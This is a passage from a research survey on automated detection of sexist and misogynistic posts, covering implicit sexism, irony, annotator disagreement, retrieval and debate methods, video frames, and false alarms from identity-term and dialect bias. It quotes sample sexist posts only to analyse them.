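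A classifier that relies on telltale words will miss sexist posts that lack them. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, studied this problem using 5,000 widely shared tweets addressed to the actress Amber Heard, who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Perspective's toxicity score averaged 0.57 for explicitly misogynistic tweets, 0.49 for implicitly misogynistic ones and 0.19 for the rest. Scores for the implicit tweets were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so most fell below the recommended threshold of 0.7.

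A low toxicity score for a polite but misogynistic tweet is correct under Perspective's definition of toxicity, so the mistake is using that score to look for misogyny.

In *Latent Hatred*, an influential earlier project, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and deliberately discarded those that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained listed slurs or profanity. Only 3.2% of the remaining hateful tweets contained an expletive, compared with about 70% in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. Most of the groups targeted race or religion, so the results are only indirectly relevant to sexism.

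Perspective had an F1 of 0.55 at telling implicit hate from harmless tweets, compared with 0.64 for the best word-count model and 0.70 for the best version of BERT. BERT's advantage shows that some of the information that word counts miss lies in how words combine. But BERT did only moderately well even after training on thousands of these tweets, so the lack of obvious words is only part of the problem.

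### A premise the reader has to supply

One of the posts that all ten EDOS systems missed reads "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" On the surface it praises women, or at least encourages them. A reader gets from there to the insult in a few steps:

1. The writer claims that science and engineering are not hard.
2. The evidence for the claim is that women can do them.
3. This is evidence only if whatever women can do must be easy.
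4. So the writer takes it for granted that women are less able than other people.

The third step does not appear in the post. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) calls it a *warrant*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the unstated link that makes a piece of evidence support a claim. Readers supply it without noticing because they already know the stereotype, and the mocking spelling confirms that they have read the post correctly.

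A word-count model can't infer the post's unstated premise that women are less able at STEM. "STEM", "hard", "can" and "too" are about as common in harmless posts as in sexist ones, and "wamans" is probably missing from the model's vocabulary, in which case it adds nothing to the score. Correcting the spelling wouldn't help much, because a supportive post can use nearly the same words, as in "STEM ain't just for men, women can do it too!" The argument is also harmless when it is about people who really are less able at STEM, as in "STEM ain't hard, beginners can do it too!" The original post is insulting because it makes that argument about women.

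An encoder can represent the relation between two parts of a sentence because its vectors depend on context, but it still has to learn from labelled posts that the relation matters. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hate group tweets that their best model had missed and found that 19% depended on an implied relation between parts of the text, as in "I like him and he's white". Another 11% required common sense about social norms, such as the idea that people who depend on others rank below them. The largest group, 25%, depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, such as a headline that mentions the religion of three convicts.

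Large language models can often state the missing premise when asked. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) had eight now-dated models explain why posts from the animosity and prejudiced discussion categories of EDOS were sexist. Human evaluators rated 79% to 92% of the explanations as very relevant, depending on the model. But the same models also argued that these posts were *not* sexist, and the evaluators rated 71% to 94% of those arguments as very relevant. Explaining an implied insult is evidently a different task from deciding whether the writer meant it. When Guo and colleagues asked only whether posts were sexist, the models' F-scores ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.88.

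### A friendly tone

Positive words can make a sexist post harder to detect. If most training posts containing words like "beautiful" and "love" are harmless, a classifier learns to count those words as evidence against sexism. A compliment, even a sexist one, then starts with a lower sexism score than a neutral remark.

Jha and Mamidi used a program that adds up the positive and negative words and phrases in a tweet. It rated 83% of the benevolently sexist tweets as positive and 86% of the hostile ones as negative. A detector that looked for hostility would therefore have missed most of the benevolent tweets.

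In *BeyondGender*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how tone affects the detection of misogyny in English and Chinese. Annotators first decided whether each comment was sexist towards women or men. They then labelled the tone of each sexist comment as hostile or mild, with "mild" covering both benevolent and neutral phrasing. They also labelled whether the comment was misogynistic, counting prejudice as well as hatred. The researchers fine-tuned three encoders and prompted several LLMs with a few examples. The table shows the share of misogynistic comments that each model failed to recognise as misogynistic.

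| Model | English, hostile | English, mild | Chinese, hostile | Chinese, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5% | 5% | 31% | 47% |
| RoBERTa | 5% | 9% | 20% | 32% |
| DeBERTa | 2% | 0% | 29% | 47% |
| ChatGLM | 8% | 18% | 29% | 32% |
| Baichuan | 5% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4% | 9% | 7% | 20% |

In Chinese, every model missed more mild misogyny than hostile misogyny, and most also wrongly labeled more hostile comments than mild ones as misogynistic. In English, the LLMs missed more of the mild misogyny, but the encoders showed no clear pattern. They had little chance to show one because they labeled almost everything misogynistic, and so missed little misogyny of either tone. Of the sexist English comments that were not misogynistic, BERT and RoBERTa mislabeled about three-quarters or more, and DeBERTa mislabeled nearly all.

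The English figures are also weak evidence because the test contained only about 22 mild misogynistic comments, going by the proportions Luo and colleagues report. One comment therefore changes a score by almost five percentage points. The Chinese results are stronger evidence, although both sets of results come from models that are now several generations old.

### Irony and jokes

The literal meaning of an ironic post differs from what its writer means. For example, the EDOS systems missed the post "either you worship women or you're a misogynist". Taken literally, it condemns misogyny, but the writer is mocking people who complain about misogyny.

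Strathern and Pfeffer found that tweets they classed as cynical or sarcastic had the lowest average toxicity score of any kind of misogyny, 0.36. One such tweet calmly thanked Heard "for proving that male victims will never be taken seriously", and Perspective gave it 0.28. Anyone who knows about the case can tell that the thanks are insincere, but nothing in the wording shows it.

Jokes usually combine irony with an unstated premise. Another post that all the EDOS systems missed was about a "smart car" that won't start when the wife is in the driving seat. Readers get the joke only if they supply the stereotype that women drive badly, since the post literally describes a fault in a car.

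Human annotators for *MuSeD* (2025), a dataset of Spanish social media videos, found implicit sexism the hardest kind to label because they couldn't be sure what the creator intended. In one video, the speaker tells "ecosexuals" to respect plants, always get their consent and carry a contract for safe sex. The speaker may be mocking rules about sexual consent, and so the women who ask for them, or may just be making a silly joke about plants.

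Irony seems to be an exception in the hate group data. The best model missed only 9% of the tweets in that category, compared with 36% of those that subtly incited violence, often by celebrating a hate group. The low miss rate may reflect how the ironic tweets were collected. ElSherief and colleagues had only 134 at first and brought the total to 797, partly by adding tweets that a classifier had already picked out as ironic. They warn that such tweets may be easier than average to classify. They expanded two other small categories in the same way, and the model's miss rates on those were low too.

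### Too few examples

The extra tweets may also have helped simply by giving the model more to learn from. Subtle sexism is rare in most training sets. The 14,000 training posts of EDOS include 64 backhanded compliments and 47 condescending explanations, together less than 1% of the posts. With training batches of 32 posts, a backhanded compliment appears about once in seven batches. These compliments also share little wording, whereas a slur looks much the same in every post.

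Training and testing do little to correct this. A classifier that missed all 32 posts of these two types in the EDOS test but got every other post right would still have a macro-F1 of 0.99. A competing team could gain far more by correctly classifying the other 938 sexist posts.

*Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* reports that the Italian datasets on misogyny also contain very few implicit messages. Only 17 of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025 fully addressed implicit hate, according to a review summarised in Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026).

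In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) had a language model write additional examples of each EDOS type, guided by the type's definition. Together with a vote among several models, this raised macro-F1 on the eleven types by 4.1 points over earlier systems. For the yes-or-no task, they took posts that a classifier had got wrong and added an explanation of what each one implies. One of these posts thanks "all the women who are still sensible", which suggests that most are not. The gain on this task was 1.5 points.

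These gains are modest, and we can't tell how much the synthetic examples contributed because Khan and colleagues combined several changes. The EDOS misses also suggest that rarity is only part of the explanation. Threats and prejudiced discussion have almost the same number of training posts (310 and 333), yet all ten systems missed 10% of the threats and 17% of the prejudiced discussion. That difference could be chance, since each category has fewer than 100 test posts, but it matches the gap between incitement and support for systemic discrimination in the previous section.

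### Are subtle posts just ambiguous?

Annotators disagree more about subtle posts. Guo and colleagues counted how often the three EDOS annotators disagreed about whether a post was sexist. Every post in the table had the final label "sexist".

| Type | Posts | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Casual use of gendered slurs | 910 | 30.5% |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 368 | 49.7% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 68 | 55.9% |
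| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | 56.1% |
| Immutable differences and stereotypes | 596 | 61.7% |
| Backhanded compliments | 91 | 72.5% |

The three annotators unanimously recognised only 25 of the 91 backhanded compliments as sexist. Such disagreement makes training harder, since similar compliments may get opposite labels. It also raises an objection to calling these posts "missed" sexism, because if trained annotators with shared guidelines can't agree that a post is sexist, a classifier that doesn't flag it may not be wrong.

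(Disagreement about the finer type is weaker support for the objection. Khan and colleagues found no backhanded compliment in the test set that all three annotators had assigned to the same type, but the same was true of threats of harm, which are hardly subtle.)

The best test of the objection is to reread the misses. The two EDOS researchers who reread 100 of the 162 shared errors blamed the label for 24 and considered the other 76 real mistakes by the systems, including 52 cases of missed sexism. Going by their counts, 7 of the 24 mistaken labels were on harmless posts that the annotators had called sexist, so 52 of the 59 apparent misses were real. (The percentages in the paper are the reverse of the counts. If the percentages are correct, the figure is 52 of 69.) The researchers therefore judged at least three-quarters of the apparent misses to be real, but they had helped to write the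 guidelines and were bound to read posts in light of them.

By the same counts, in the other 17 mistaken labels, annotators had marked sexist posts as harmless, so a dissenting vote is sometimes an annotator's mistake. People overlook subtle sexism for some of the same reasons that classifiers do, and training helps them notice it. ElSherief and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time on the type of implicit hate in a tweet, while three research assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 after seven rounds of practice and discussion, and 0.55 in a later check.

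Strathern and Pfeffer's two annotators agreed almost as well on implicit misogyny (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74) as on explicit misogyny (0.78). They had an unusual advantage because every tweet concerned one well-known dispute, and they followed the links and watched the videos. One of them had also helped design the categories. Still, the result shows that implied misogyny can be clear to readers who know the background.

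Samory and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether crowd workers recognise benevolent sexism. They gave workers 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires on sexism and related attitudes, and the majority agreed with the psychologists' classification of 743 of them. The 21 exceptions were mostly benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Then five workers relabelled each of 678 tweets from Jha and Mamidi's benevolent collection, and a majority found only 183 (27%) sexist. This is weaker evidence against the earlier labels than it seems, because the instructions told workers to choose "not sexist" if a tweet didn't directly state a sexist opinion, which rules out much of what makes a compliment sexist. Workers also judged only 41% of the hostile tweets they relabelled to be sexist.

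Some missed posts are ambiguous, but most of those that anyone has checked are not. The joke about the smart car, the remark about STEM and the question about choking a woman are clear to anyone who knows the stereotype. Posts that criticise one woman are often unclear. "This woman is just stupid" may be a verdict on something she did or an expression of contempt for women, and readers can't tell which from the post alone. The EDOS annotators also struggled with stereotypes presented as speculation, such as one post's theory that birth control must have led women to have more sex with the most desirable men. Kirk and colleagues considered 9 of the 24 mistaken labels to be grey areas, where the right label could change with the context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines.

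In other cases, people agree on what a post means but disagree about whether it is sexist, as with "Women are happier when a man handles the money." Luo and colleagues thought that EDOS defined sexism too broadly by including debates about inequality and insults provoked by someone's behaviour, and they relabelled about 4,800 of its posts under narrower rules. Knowing who wrote a post and what it replied to can settle what the writer meant, but not whether the post should count as sexist. A platform has to define sexism before it can count the sexist posts it misses.

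## Adding context and background knowledge to catch implied misogyny

Readers often know things that a classifier isn't given, such as which article a comment replies to, who the people mentioned are, or what a slang word means. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by prompting models to state what a post implies, looking up names and slang, having models debate difficult posts, and giving them the accompanying images.

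### Asking for the unstated assumption

*Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* tested whether LLMs recognise implicit misogyny better when they first state the assumption behind it. Its Italian test set, ImplicIT-Mis, contains 1,120 Facebook comments, most of them replies to news articles about women. One of the researchers, who has been a target of misogyny, chose the comments by hand, and all 1,120 are misogynistic. So are the 2,409 posts in the English set, SBIC+, most of which come from an existing collection of biased posts. (The researchers use "misogyny" broadly, to cover benevolent as well as hostile ways of keeping women in their place.)

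Neither set contained harmless posts, so the researchers could report only recall. Fine-tuned encoders had a recall of 0.38 in Italian and 0.34 in English. The table shows the recall of two small LLMs, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, when prompted with a few worked examples.

| What the prompt asked for | Llama, Italian | Llama, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a yes or no | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
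| The implied assumption, then a yes or no | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.461 | 0.685 |
| The claim and its warrant (the unstated link), then a yes or no | 0.725 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Stating the assumption seems to have hurt Llama and helped Mistral, but neither effect is easy to interpret. Llama refused to answer many of the English prompts, and the researchers counted each refusal as a "no". If they had counted refusals as "yes", asking for the assumption would have raised Llama's English recall from 0.827 to 0.914. Mistral may have improved just because the worked examples taught it to answer "yes" more often. The plain prompt had three "yes" examples and three "no" examples, while the other two prompts had only "yes" examples.

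The researchers also read the models' explanations for 150 posts in each language. The implied assumption was missing from 68% of the Italian explanations and 50% of the English ones.

| Failure | Italian | English | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference with no clearer cause | 42 | 34 | Found no assumption about women in a joke about running over an ex with a bus |
| Missed irony | 2 | 26 | Took a joke about calling one's wife a "sandwich making machine" as a remark about one couple |
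| Unknown person | 17 | 0 | Read an unflattering comparison with Moana Pozzi, a porn actress, as praise of Pozzi's singing |
| Missed metaphor | 14 | 1 | Read "Put a stuffed animal between them and they fight over it" as "Men argue easily" |
| Took the post's side | 12 | 9 | Explained a post that blames rape victims by repeating its view |
| Mistranslation | 10 | – | Connected a phrase about a midnight complaint with witches |
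| Right assumption, wrong label | 3 | 4 | Saw that a post about makeup judged women by their looks, but answered "no" |

An encyclopedia could help with the 17 Italian comments about people the model didn't know, and a dictionary could help with some of the mistranslations. Most of the other failures are mistakes of interpretation, which more facts might not fix.

A correct label did not always mean that the model had understood the post. In English, 37% of correct labels came with a wrong explanation. Prompting a model for its reasoning could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Llama labelled an Italian comment calling a woman an "anorexic liar" as misogynistic, but changed its answer when prompted to give its reasoning, which was that anorexia also affects men. The Italian word endings show that the comment is about a woman.

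A follow-up, *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025), gave nine LLMs a list of 13 patterns, such as victim blaming and double standards, and asked which each post contained. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had a macro-F1 of only 0.13 in English and 0.22 in Italian, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for random guessing. Human experts also found the task hard. In a pilot, their agreement (average kappa) was 0.46 in English and 0.34 in Italian. The other models were small, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

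### Looking up names, slang and ideas

Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, tried to supply the missing knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to an LLM's prompt. They tested three sources separately: Wikipedia, slang entries from Wiktionary, and two academic books on misogyny and anti-feminism. Their system works as follows:

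1. It searches the comment, and the news headline if there is one, for names. It completes partial names from nearby capitalised words, and separately checks each word against the slang list.
2. It fetches Wikipedia pages for the names and dictionary entries for the slang. From the books, it takes the two passages closest in meaning to the comment, provided they are close enough. To measure closeness, it turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors' directions.
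3. It shortens the results. Each sentence on a Wikipedia page gets 3 points for mentioning the name, 2 for a word such as "femicide" or "harassment", and 1 for being among the first three sentences. The system keeps at most eight sentences per page. For slang, it keeps only the meanings that Wiktionary marks as vulgar, derogatory or offensive.
4. It ranks the Wikipedia pages, keeps up to three per name, and drops sentences from Wikipedia and the books that are too far in meaning from the comment.
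5. It adds what is left to the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B states the implied assumption and answers yes or no.

One comment in ImplicIT-Mis, posted under a headline suggesting Elena Cecchettin as woman of the year, praises dignified silence and complains about turning a tragedy into a spectacle. Without retrieval, the model explained the comment as meaning that women are exploited to attract audiences. The system then retrieved the Wikipedia page on the murder of Elena's sister Giulia by an ex-boyfriend, including a sentence about a public letter in which Elena blamed patriarchy. With this information, the model better explained the comment as meaning that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity.

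The availability of background text varied by source and dataset. Wikipedia supplied text for 87% of the Italian comments but only 3% of the English posts, which rarely name anyone. Slang entries were available for 10% of the Italian comments and 57% of the English posts, and book passages for 30% and 41%. Only the Italian comments came with headlines. The table shows recall with prompts in the same language as the comments or posts.

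| What the model received | Italian comments | English posts |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 0.838 | 0.966 |
| Text and headline | 0.865 | – |
| The same, plus Wikipedia | 0.881 | 0.962 |
| The same, plus slang | 0.916 | 0.806 |
| The same, plus feminist books | 0.923 | 0.723 |

With English prompts, the headline made a larger difference for the Italian comments, raising recall from 0.771 to 0.891. Adding Wikipedia lowered recall to 0.853, and adding slang left it almost unchanged at 0.895.

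The retrieved text probably doesn't account for all of the Italian gains. With Italian prompts and the headline, the model missed about 151 comments. If comments with a slang entry were no more likely than others to be missed, only about 15 of the 151 had one. Yet the slang version caught about 57 more comments than the headline version. By the same estimate, about 45 of the missed comments had a book passage, and the book version caught about 65 more than the headline version. Each version also had its own instructions and worked examples, which may have changed the answers more than the definitions and passages did.

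### Why recall is not enough

Both sets contain only misogynistic posts, so a program that labelled every post misogynistic would have a recall of 1.0 and beat every system in the table. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that interprets more comments correctly from one that flags comments more readily. This matters because LLMs can already flag too much, as GPT-5.6 Terra did on the Arabic comments in MuDAS.

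Some of the gain may come from the models answering "yes" more often. As in the earlier study, every worked example in the retrieval prompts has the answer "yes". When Crescenzi and colleagues added Wikipedia to a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, its recall on the Italian comments rose from 0.754 to 0.949, above the 8B model's 0.881. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the comments better. The falls on the English set show that extra text doesn't always push a model towards "yes", but they don't show how often it flagged harmless posts.

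Keeping only the offensive meanings of slang could cause more false alarms. For example, the model might receive a farmer's post about an escaped cow along with a definition of "cow" as an insult for a woman.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, of which 500 are misogynistic. A model with a recall of 0.77 that also flags 5% of harmless comments would catch 385 misogynistic comments and raise 475 false alarms, a precision of 0.45. If background knowledge raised its recall to 0.92 but also raised the share of harmless comments it flagged to 15%, it would catch 460 and raise 1,425 false alarms, a precision of 0.24. This would look like an improvement on a test that measured only recall. To measure false alarms, the test also needs harmless replies to the same articles, including replies that mention the same people and use the same slang.

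### Better explanations

The evidence that retrieval improves explanations is stronger. Two of the researchers rated explanations for 100 posts in each language without knowing which system had written them. An explanation got 0 if the post or the retrieved text didn't support it, 1 if it was partly right, and 2 if it identified the implied assumption with clear support.

In Italian, the average was 0.59 without retrieval, 0.66 with Wikipedia, 0.77 with slang and 0.93 with the feminist books, and the overall advantage of retrieval was statistically significant. In English, the model averaged 1.36 with the books and 1.35 without retrieval, which is almost no improvement.

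The raters also chose the explanation they preferred. In Italian, they chose one written with retrieval 88 times and one written without it 18 times; in English, the counts were 86 and 27. These counts overstate the advantage of retrieval, because raters usually had more than one retrieval explanation to choose from. Given the number of explanations of each kind, random choices would have favoured retrieval by about 2.3 to 1 in Italian and 2 to 1 in English. The actual ratios were 4.9 to 1 and 3.2 to 1, so some advantage remains.

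Even the best Italian average was below 1, the score for a partly right explanation, and the rater preferred none of the explanations in 61 of the 200 Italian judgments. Sometimes the system retrieved the right term but the model still explained the post incorrectly. One English post uses the incel insult "roastie" to mock a woman for thinking that women can be "forever alone". The system looked up "roastie" correctly, but the model explained the post as a remark about promiscuity, when the joke depends on the incel belief that women can always find a partner.

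### Sending doubtful posts to a debate

Alajmi and Pergola's method, published in July 2026, is meant to get more out of the knowledge already in large models, without looking anything up. It uses those models only for posts that are difficult for a smaller model. The tests include harmless posts, so false alarms lower the scores.

The small model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, first estimates the probability of each label. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the system accepts that label. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it would accept "sexist" at 0.95 but send the post to a debate if "sexist" were the most likely label at only 0.55. When there are more than two labels, a debate starts only if the two highest probabilities are also close together. Alajmi and Pergola set the thresholds using the development posts.

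In the debate, a large model plays six characters: a linguist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a gender studies scholar, a victim of sexism and an ordinary person. Each gives a label, a reason and a confidence score. The model then writes a discussion in which the characters respond to each other and may change their minds. It summarises the discussion, and another large model chooses the final label. In one example, a tweet accuses a reality show contestant of playing the "victim card". Five characters called it sexist because it dismisses a woman's distress as manipulation, but the lawyer disagreed before and after the discussion.

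The table shows macro-F1 for EDOS and F1 on the sexist class for EXIST.

| Task | Small model alone | With debate | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS, sexist or not | 0.899 | 0.921 | 0.882 |
| EDOS, four categories | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.733 |
| EDOS, eleven types | 0.419 | 0.590 | 0.602 |
| EXIST 2025, sexist or not | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.817 |

For the yes-or-no decision, the debate raised the score by 0.022 on EDOS and 0.014 on EXIST. The paper's headline gain of 4.48% on EDOS is measured against the best earlier score, which the small model had already passed without debate.

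The gain on the eleven types is much larger, but more than four-fifths of it comes from two types with a combined 32 test posts. F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.97 on backhanded compliments and from 0.10 to 0.93 on condescending explanations. Those scores mean the system found every post of both types, with only three false alarms. This is hard to believe, given how often the annotators disagreed about backhanded compliments. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these two scores.

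Detection got worse for some types of misogyny. F1 on support for the mistreatment of individual women, for example, fell from 0.41 to 0.19. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that this type depends on fine distinctions in the annotation rules, such as whether a post blames a victim or states a risk. The small model had learned those distinctions from labelled posts, whereas the characters in the debate used their own.

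It is also unclear how much the debate itself contributed. The large models have about 70 billion parameters while the small one has 3 billion, and the debate prompts include definitions and examples. A single call to a large model with the same definitions might have produced part of the gain.

That would take much less compute. Each debated post needs nine calls: six for the opinions and one each for the discussion, summary and judgment. Debating a fifth of the 4,000 EDOS test posts would take 7,200 calls to large models. A platform could reduce the number of calls by lowering the threshold, but fewer posts would then get a second look.

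### Meaning carried by images

Sometimes the missing information is in a picture. *What is Beneath Misogyny* (2025) presents a system that analyzes a meme's text and image together. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) does the same kind of test on video. Its dataset, FineMuSe, adds 428 YouTube Shorts to the 400 TikTok and BitChute videos of MuSeD, all in Spanish. About half the videos are sexist, under a definition that includes discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity.

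Several LLMs classified the videos from a transcript alone, and again with two to ten still frames added. For the YouTube videos, the table shows the models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question and their macro-F1 on four overlapping categories: stereotypes, denial of inequality, discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, and objectification.

| Model | Accuracy, transcript | Accuracy, with frames | Categories, transcript | Categories, with frames |
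|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.8% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 78.1% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.4% | 71.3% | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Frames made little difference to whether a model recognised a video as sexist. Claude's gain of 2.8 points amounts to 12 videos, and it gained only three on the TikTok and BitChute videos. The frames helped much more with naming the kind of sexism, where all three models improved on both parts of the dataset.

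Even when given video frames, the models often missed objectification that was visible but not spoken. In one video, a voice advises men to speak only when necessary and to master a cold gaze, while the images sexualise a woman's body. Claude recognised the stereotype in the advice but missed the objectification. Objectification was rare, and annotators often disagreed about it, so scores for this category are unreliable. The models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may read images better.

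Three annotators also compared Claude's explanations for 100 videos with explanations written by people, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally, except that one annotator found the human explanations significantly more relevant.

The measured gains in detecting sexism are small, at about two points from the debate and up to three from video frames. The gains in naming the kind of sexism are larger, but the largest of these are based on very few posts. Retrieval has improved explanations of Italian comments that people had already identified as misogynistic. Those explanations could help a moderator justify removing a comment, but nobody has yet shown that retrieval helps decide which comments to remove.

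## Harmless posts flagged by mistake

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reports that classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets could label "You are a good woman" as sexist. Mistakes like this often affect the people moderation is meant to protect, such as women describing how men have treated them.

### How "woman" becomes a sign of abuse

Words for groups of people can become shortcuts, as "chess" did in the invented tournament posts, if they are more common in abusive training posts than in harmless ones. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this pattern in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then about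 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). Their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

The word "feminist" appeared in 0.05% of toxic comments and 0.05% of all comments, so it did not indicate toxicity in that dataset, though it easily could in a dataset of sexist posts.

Suppose a sexism dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 2,400 are sexist. The word "woman" occurs in 1,200 of the sexist posts and 760 of the harmless ones, so 61% of the posts containing it are sexist, compared with 24% of the whole dataset. A word-counting model therefore gives any post containing "woman" a starting score of 0.61, already above a threshold of 0.5. The other words in "I am a woman" are too common to lower the score much, so the model flags the sentence.

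As with "chess", testing on held-back posts doesn't expose the problem.

### Measuring the bias

Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since each term appears in the same sentences, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms.

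They summarised the differences in one number:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same share among harmless sentences containing the term t. A matching formula uses the share of abusive sentences that the classifier misses.

If a classifier flags 30 of 100 harmless sentences about a woman and 10 of the same 100 sentences about a man, its overall false positive rate is 0.20. The equality difference is then |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.20, which equals the gap between the two groups' rates because the groups are the same size. This measures how evenly the errors are spread, not how many there are. A classifier that flagged 90 harmless sentences in each group would score 0, the best possible result.

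The result also depends on the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that don't depend on it, and came with a test set of real comments in which crowd workers had labelled the identities mentioned. Several of these measures use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses.

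Take eight invented posts:

| | Scores of harmless posts | Scores of abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Don't mention women | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.7 |

Within each row, every abusive post scores higher than every harmless one, so both AUCs are 1. The bias appears only in comparisons between rows. There are four ways to pair a harmless post about women with an abusive post about something else. In one of these pairs the harmless post scores higher (0.6 against 0.4), which gives an AUC of 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the abusive post at 0.4 also flags the harmless one at 0.6.

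The harm from these mistakes depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss being gay, whereas a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, may publish comments about being gay sooner than others.

### Results for words about women

Park and colleagues used templates to build 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered word, such as "man" or "woman", and tested several neural networks that predate BERT. One network trained on the sexist tweets had an AUC of 0.91 on held-back tweets but only 0.64 on the paired sentences. It flagged harmless sentences about women roughly 26 percentage points more often than the same sentences about men.

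Networks trained on a larger dataset of abusive tweets, which Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released in 2018, had gaps below 5 points. Park and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the dataset's size, class balance and more systematic collection. The dataset also covers all kinds of abuse, so words for women are less closely associated with the abusive label.

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, repeated the exercise with tweets from the 2018 AMI competition and terms for women. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.72 on the competition's test tweets and 0.63 on 1,464 template sentences. One of their harmless templates, "___ should be protected", is close to the paternalism that Glick and Fiske call benevolent sexism when the blank is filled with "women", so flagging it is not clearly a mistake.

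### African American English

A classifier can also penalise a post for its dialect, even if the post doesn't mention identity. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example in which Perspective assigned a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", although the second sentence is ordinary, inoffensive African American English.

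Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words, and trained classifiers on two widely used datasets. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on Founta's tweets wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% abusive, respectively. Yet the first classifier's accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier did too.

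The false alarm rates may even understate the problem. If annotators had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it counted as correct.

To test whether annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers relabel 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. These results are good evidence that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, though some of the drop could come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

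### HateCheck

Template tests of identity terms cover only one cause of false alarms. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the 29 tests in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, for a total of 3,728 sentences. Many of these come from templates filled in with terms for seven groups, including women. Röttger and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label.

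One interviewee described people quoting an abuser to call out the abuse and the system flagging the quotation. HateCheck therefore has two tests of *counter-speech*, or replies that oppose hate. One uses replies that quote the hateful remark, and the other uses replies that refer to it without quoting it. Another test covers *reclaimed slurs*, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way.

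The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that four models classified correctly. The Llama 3 figures come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over prompts with different definitions of hate speech.

| Test | Example | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech with a quotation | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27 | 33 | 16 | 6 |
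| Counter-speech without one | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 29 | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Reclaimed slurs | A friendly greeting with a slur | 40 | 33 | 28 | 29 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 13 | 12 | 4 | 63 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 21 | 59 | 84 | 92 |
| Positive mention | "I love [group]." | 22 | 53 | 54 | 85 |

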